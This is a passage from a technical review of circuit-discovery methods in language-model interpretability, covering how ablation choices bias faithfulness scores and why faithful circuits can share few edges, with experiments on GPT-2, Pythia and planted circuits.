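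For example, suppose a component in the circuit activates only when its inputs add up to more than 3. In the full model, an edge inside the circuit and an edge outside it each supply 2. If the experimenter zeroes the outside edge, the total drops from 4 to 2 and the component does not activate, even though the inside edge still supplies 2.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) had already distinguished two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information that the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information that may conflict with what the remaining components supply. Their optimal ablation, which MIB also tests, inserts the least harmful constant, and they treated any additional damage from another ablation as spoofing. For the median component on IOI, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 33.0% of that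 with mean ablation and 17.7% of that with random resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement value.

Resampling from a matched prompt can reduce this problem. When Li and Janson resampled from a prompt that differed only in its names, the loss with the best constant was 88.9% of the loss with resampling for the median component. Benchmarks such as MIB use matched prompts, so their context distortion may be milder than results from random resampling suggest.

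*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods create unusual activations, and noted that these can be harmless. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that successful activation patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models almost never relied on neurons outside their normal range.

### Restoring the missing inputs

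To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiments, including some pairs that contained a reference. The two circuits in each pair differed in agreement by at least half a point, and each pair was misranked on both validation and test prompts. The researchers then gave some of the excluded edges the values they have in the full model on the same prompt, without changing the circuits.

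They grouped excluded edges by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair if it gave the circuit with higher agreement the higher score on both the validation prompts and the test prompts. They found at least one repair for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically restored the inputs of a single component, about 17 edges.

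The ranking in these cases clearly depends on what the excluded edges carry. We can be less certain that distortion caused the original error, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 9% chance of reversing the ranking for any reason, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 61% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 99% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the attempts weren't independent, but the high success rate could arise from rankings that are easy to reverse.

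Checking the repairs on test prompts rules out selections that worked only by luck on the validation prompts, but many other changes might also have reversed the ranking. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes those rankings wrong. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and didn't test whether the location of the restored edges matters.

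Distorted context can't by itself explain why faithfulness and agreement disagree in the resampling cases, even though restoration repaired 49 of the 50. Both measures come from runs with resample ablation, which distorts the context in the same way for each. The disagreement must also involve the different prompts or the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Distortion could still contribute by shifting probabilities without changing answers.

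Restoration also can't distinguish background signals from missing parts of the circuit. In the example with a threshold of 3, restoring the outside edge makes the component work again. We can reasonably call that edge background if it carries 2 on every prompt, but if it carries 2 only on certain prompts, it may be information the circuit should have included. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, and they didn't measure agreement again after restoring them.

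The IOI experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the parts a circuit excludes sometimes help determine the model's answer. They added 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the annotated circuit. On new prompts, the share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions with a similar structure reached between 17% and 41%, so the choice of heads mattered. Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence. When the researchers gave these heads information from a version with "snack" as the object, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

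### Planted circuits as the worse candidate

The better circuit is defined as the one that agrees with the model more often, so ranking the planted circuit first can count as an error. On tasks 2, 58 and 103, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model on essentially every answer, while the planted circuits agreed on 97.78%, 98.78% and 99.41%. With zero ablation, the planted circuit got the higher faithfulness score in every pairing with an EAP-IG circuit on these tasks, so every pair counted as misranked.

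In at least three of the 96 repairs, the discovered circuit scored higher than the planted one after restoration. The study counts these cases as successes, though they would be failures if judged by overlap with the planted circuit.

The edit experiments are good evidence that faithfulness under resampling can distinguish a planted circuit from a badly damaged copy, and that faithfulness under zero ablation often can't. They are much weaker evidence about whether a high score means that a method has found the planted mechanism. Geng and colleagues don't report how many planted edges the discovered circuits contain, so an EAP-IG circuit that matches every answer could share most or very few of its edges with the reference.

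## Faithful circuits that share few edges

Two circuits can both reproduce a model's answers while sharing almost no edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports an extreme case for IOI in GPT-2 small. The search finds one circuit, then looks for a second while penalizing every edge in the first. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit ranks the correct name above the other name on every test sentence. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% had IoUs between 5% and 11%.

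The penalty isn't the main cause. Twenty searches without it, each from a different random start, found IOI circuits that averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy but differed a lot. On average, an edge that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in only three of the twenty. Only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, but that is a strict measure, since an edge with an 80% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all twenty only about 1% of the time.

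Overlap this low can come from redundancy in the model, from the prompts used for discovery, or from a test too weak to tell circuits apart.

### Backup heads and parallel routes

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the IOI circuit that copy the correct name only when the main heads are ablated. If a search ablates the main heads early, the backup heads become necessary, and the resulting circuit may share few edges with one that keeps the main heads.

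*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its circuits are different because they are all active when the model runs normally, but one of its results makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should still do well, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit. The search also rewards circuits whose removal ruins performance, which makes such a drop in accuracy more likely.

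The smallest circuit in the paper has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit gets 86.7% of the sentences right on its own, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head lowers the logits of names it attends to. It probably works because the head's query and key inputs are zero, so the head attends equally to every token. The head would then lower the repeated name's logit twice as much as the other name's, leaving the correct name with the higher logit.

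That would be a different algorithm from the one Wang and colleagues described, and the intact model doesn't seem to depend on it. Cutting any one of the three edges leaves the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting two lowers it to about 31%, but cutting one already breaks the path, so the drop must have another cause. Evidently, a circuit can be sufficient on its own even if the model doesn't rely on it.

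### Tests that many circuits can pass

The paper's theoretical explanation is that many sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose five edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the evidence for the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 5. The edge worth 5 is enough alone, the edges worth 1 and 4 are enough together, and so are the edges worth 2 and 3. These three circuits share no edges, and all have perfect accuracy.

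But the full model's total is 15, so each circuit accounts for only a third of it. If a test required a total of at least 13, all three would fail. A passing circuit could then leave out at most one edge, either the one worth 1 or the one worth 2, and any two passing circuits would have an IoU of at least 0.6. On this account, the model has one broad mechanism, and each circuit passes an accuracy test with a different piece of it.

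An experiment with edge pruning supports this. The lowest IoU between two runs on IOI was 0.06 when the researchers trained circuits only to pick the right name, and 0.34 when they used KL divergence to train them to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. On Docstring, the same change raised the lowest IoU from 0.11 to 0.34. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output rather than perform the task. That may be partly right, but a circuit that matches only the choice between two names also leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

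The choice of prompts can weaken the test further. Searches on mixed IOI sentences that excluded the three edges from the smallest circuit found circuits with an average accuracy of 52.3%. Searches restricted to one name order still found good circuits without those edges, and the paper takes this as evidence that none of the three is indispensable. But if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can get every sentence right by copying the first name, without detecting repetition. That circuit would score 50% on an even mix of both orders.

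### Checking every subcircuit

In a large model, a search might return different circuits because it misses the best one. Researchers can avoid this problem in very small networks by checking every candidate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maxime Méloux and others that did this for small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

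*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?", compares subcircuits of a similar network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. That makes ten connections, so there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to keep. But XOR has only four possible input combinations, each with a yes-or-no answer, so every subcircuit must produce one of 16 patterns of answers. Many subcircuits therefore give identical answers, and several had perfect accuracy. Some of these weren't contained in one another, so they differed by more than superfluous connections.

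Testing the two leading subcircuits on noisy or rescaled inputs didn't show which was better, and neither did patching them to test whether they were sufficient and necessary. Patching the rest of the network gave one set of neurons a higher score, but different choices of edges between those neurons still got identical scores. Even with every candidate available, the tests could identify the nodes in this network but not the edges.

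### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the effect of prompts in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

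Circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band. The table's last column measures how useful a band's own edges are on the other bands. To calculate this, the researchers added the edges found in only one band to the edges found in all five, then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other bands by the gain on the original band.

| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Gain on other conditions, relative to own |
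|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Overlap was lowest in the largest model, where the supposedly specialised edges were also the most widely useful. Rerunning ACDC accounted for nearly all the variation, and word frequency added only 0.01 to 0.03 to the difference in IoU. Only 1% to 2% of the edges unique to one frequency band appeared in all three of that band's runs.

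The circuits also had more in common than the edges found in all of them. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99%. The twenty IOI circuits, which have only 20 edges in common, may also have a core of edges that appear in most of them but not all.

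Swapping activations between prompts gave further evidence for a shared mechanism. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt and checked whether the model produced the other prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band hardly mattered. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so it is better evidence that the answers have the same format than that the model computes them in the same way.

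Some circuits transferred poorly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts from the higher-frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

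### Can these tests detect two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, while ablating the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers. Before running ACDC, the researchers had therefore confirmed that these six models had two separate routes.

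Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an average IoU of 0.21, slightly above the 0.14 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when they are this separate. It might still miss subtler differences, such as two bands using the same edge at different token positions, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions at once.

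### What extra connections hide

Source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of the included components, would have hidden much of this. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy when evaluated at the edge level, while the same components reached about 97% at the source level. The gap between the two evaluations was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 percentage points.

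Source-level evaluation can also fail to distinguish between different circuits. If one circuit keeps a head's edge to component A and another keeps its edge to component B, the test restores both edges in both circuits. If the edges in two circuits start at the same set of components, the test runs the same network for both, so equal scores don't help determine which edges are right.

Overlap also depends on the unit of comparison. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2 models. When they compared whole components, the circuits for any two of their tasks had an IoU of at least 0.62, and those for IOI and Boolean logic were identical in one setting. When they compared neurons, the IoU was never above 0.12.

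### New samples, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates three kinds of variation. Circuits change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution and when the wording changes. A fixed circuit's score also changes from prompt to prompt.

The paper attributes part of the first kind to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose the activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 3 to get a score of 3, but the true effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

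The paper's method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, so CEAP gets 1.4. The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were similarly faithful. So some disagreement between circuits comes from scoring errors and doesn't require several mechanisms in the model.

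Wording had a larger effect. The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because a task can have countless templates.

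The Pythia results are a reason not to infer separate mechanisms from low overlap alone. Transfer tests are more direct, and circuits don't always pass them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a circuit from one variant of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 39% on another variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. The two circuits had an IoU of 0.46, higher than the circuits that transferred well in Pythia-1.4B. But the 54-point shortfall only just exceeded the paper's 50-point allowance for noise, so this is weak evidence for two mechanisms.

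Faithfulness on a single prompt is even harder to interpret. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding more edges raised the error to about 80. The small circuit probably scored well because its errors happened to cancel.

The largest errors tended to occur on prompts where the full model showed little preference between the answers, which makes the denominator of the faithfulness ratio tiny. The absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on these prompts. The paper also finds that the most important edges contribute disproportionately more when the preference is strong, so a circuit made of those edges covers less of the total when the preference is weak. Neither a very poor score on one prompt nor a good score is therefore enough to tell whether the circuit includes every important edge.

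### Missed mechanism or another description

When a discovered circuit has little overlap with a reference, the method may have missed the mechanism, or the reference may be one of several adequate descriptions. The obvious first check is to test faithfulness at the edge level. In Pythia-160M, EAP-IG's circuits had as many edges as ACDC's and an IoU of 0.42 with them, but their accuracy was only 15%, compared with 92% for ACDC's, so EAP-IG missed something important. ACDC's circuits for different bands in Pythia-1.4B overlapped less, with an IoU of 0.37, but still averaged 86% accuracy on each other's prompts.

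Repeating the search shows how much overlap to expect. If two runs of the same method have an IoU of 0.39 with each other, an IoU of 0.37 with a reference doesn't indicate that the method failed. If the runs agree closely with each other but not with the reference, random variation in the search can't explain the mismatch. The method may have a consistent bias, or the reference may be wrong.

A circuit is less likely to have passed a faithfulness test by using a shortcut if it also works on new prompts and matches the model's full output probabilities. Removal tests can check for a second route. If the model still works without the discovered circuit and fails only when the reference circuit is removed too, it probably has two routes. If removing either circuit alone breaks the model, the edges they share are worth examining. A failure after removal isn't conclusive, because the ablation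 may have disrupted the other route.

A planted circuit should leave fewer explanations for low overlap because researchers can train the model not to have a second mechanism for the task. SIIT does this by penalizing the effects of components outside the circuit. If this training succeeds, a faithful circuit must include every planted component that affects the output. So if a discovered circuit lacks a planted component, either it misses part of the mechanism or that component has no effect.

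*All Circuits Lead to Rome* objects that benchmarks based on a known circuit assume a single correct mechanism. The objection is fair when the known circuit is an annotated one in GPT-2, but SIIT makes the assumption largely true for components, though not for edges. The XOR network shows that several sets of connections can fit equally well even after the neurons in the circuit have been determined. Low edge overlap is therefore weaker evidence that a discovery method has failed than a missing planted component is.

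Planting alone doesn't guarantee a unique circuit either. The backdoors in Gemma's adapters had several working circuits because their training didn't penalise redundancy. The routes in the two-rule transformers are known only as groups of heads and MLPs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether ACDC recovers planted edges. A direct test would be to run a method on a model with two planted routes for the same task, each with a known list of edges, and see whether it finds one route, both, or a mixture that matches neither.
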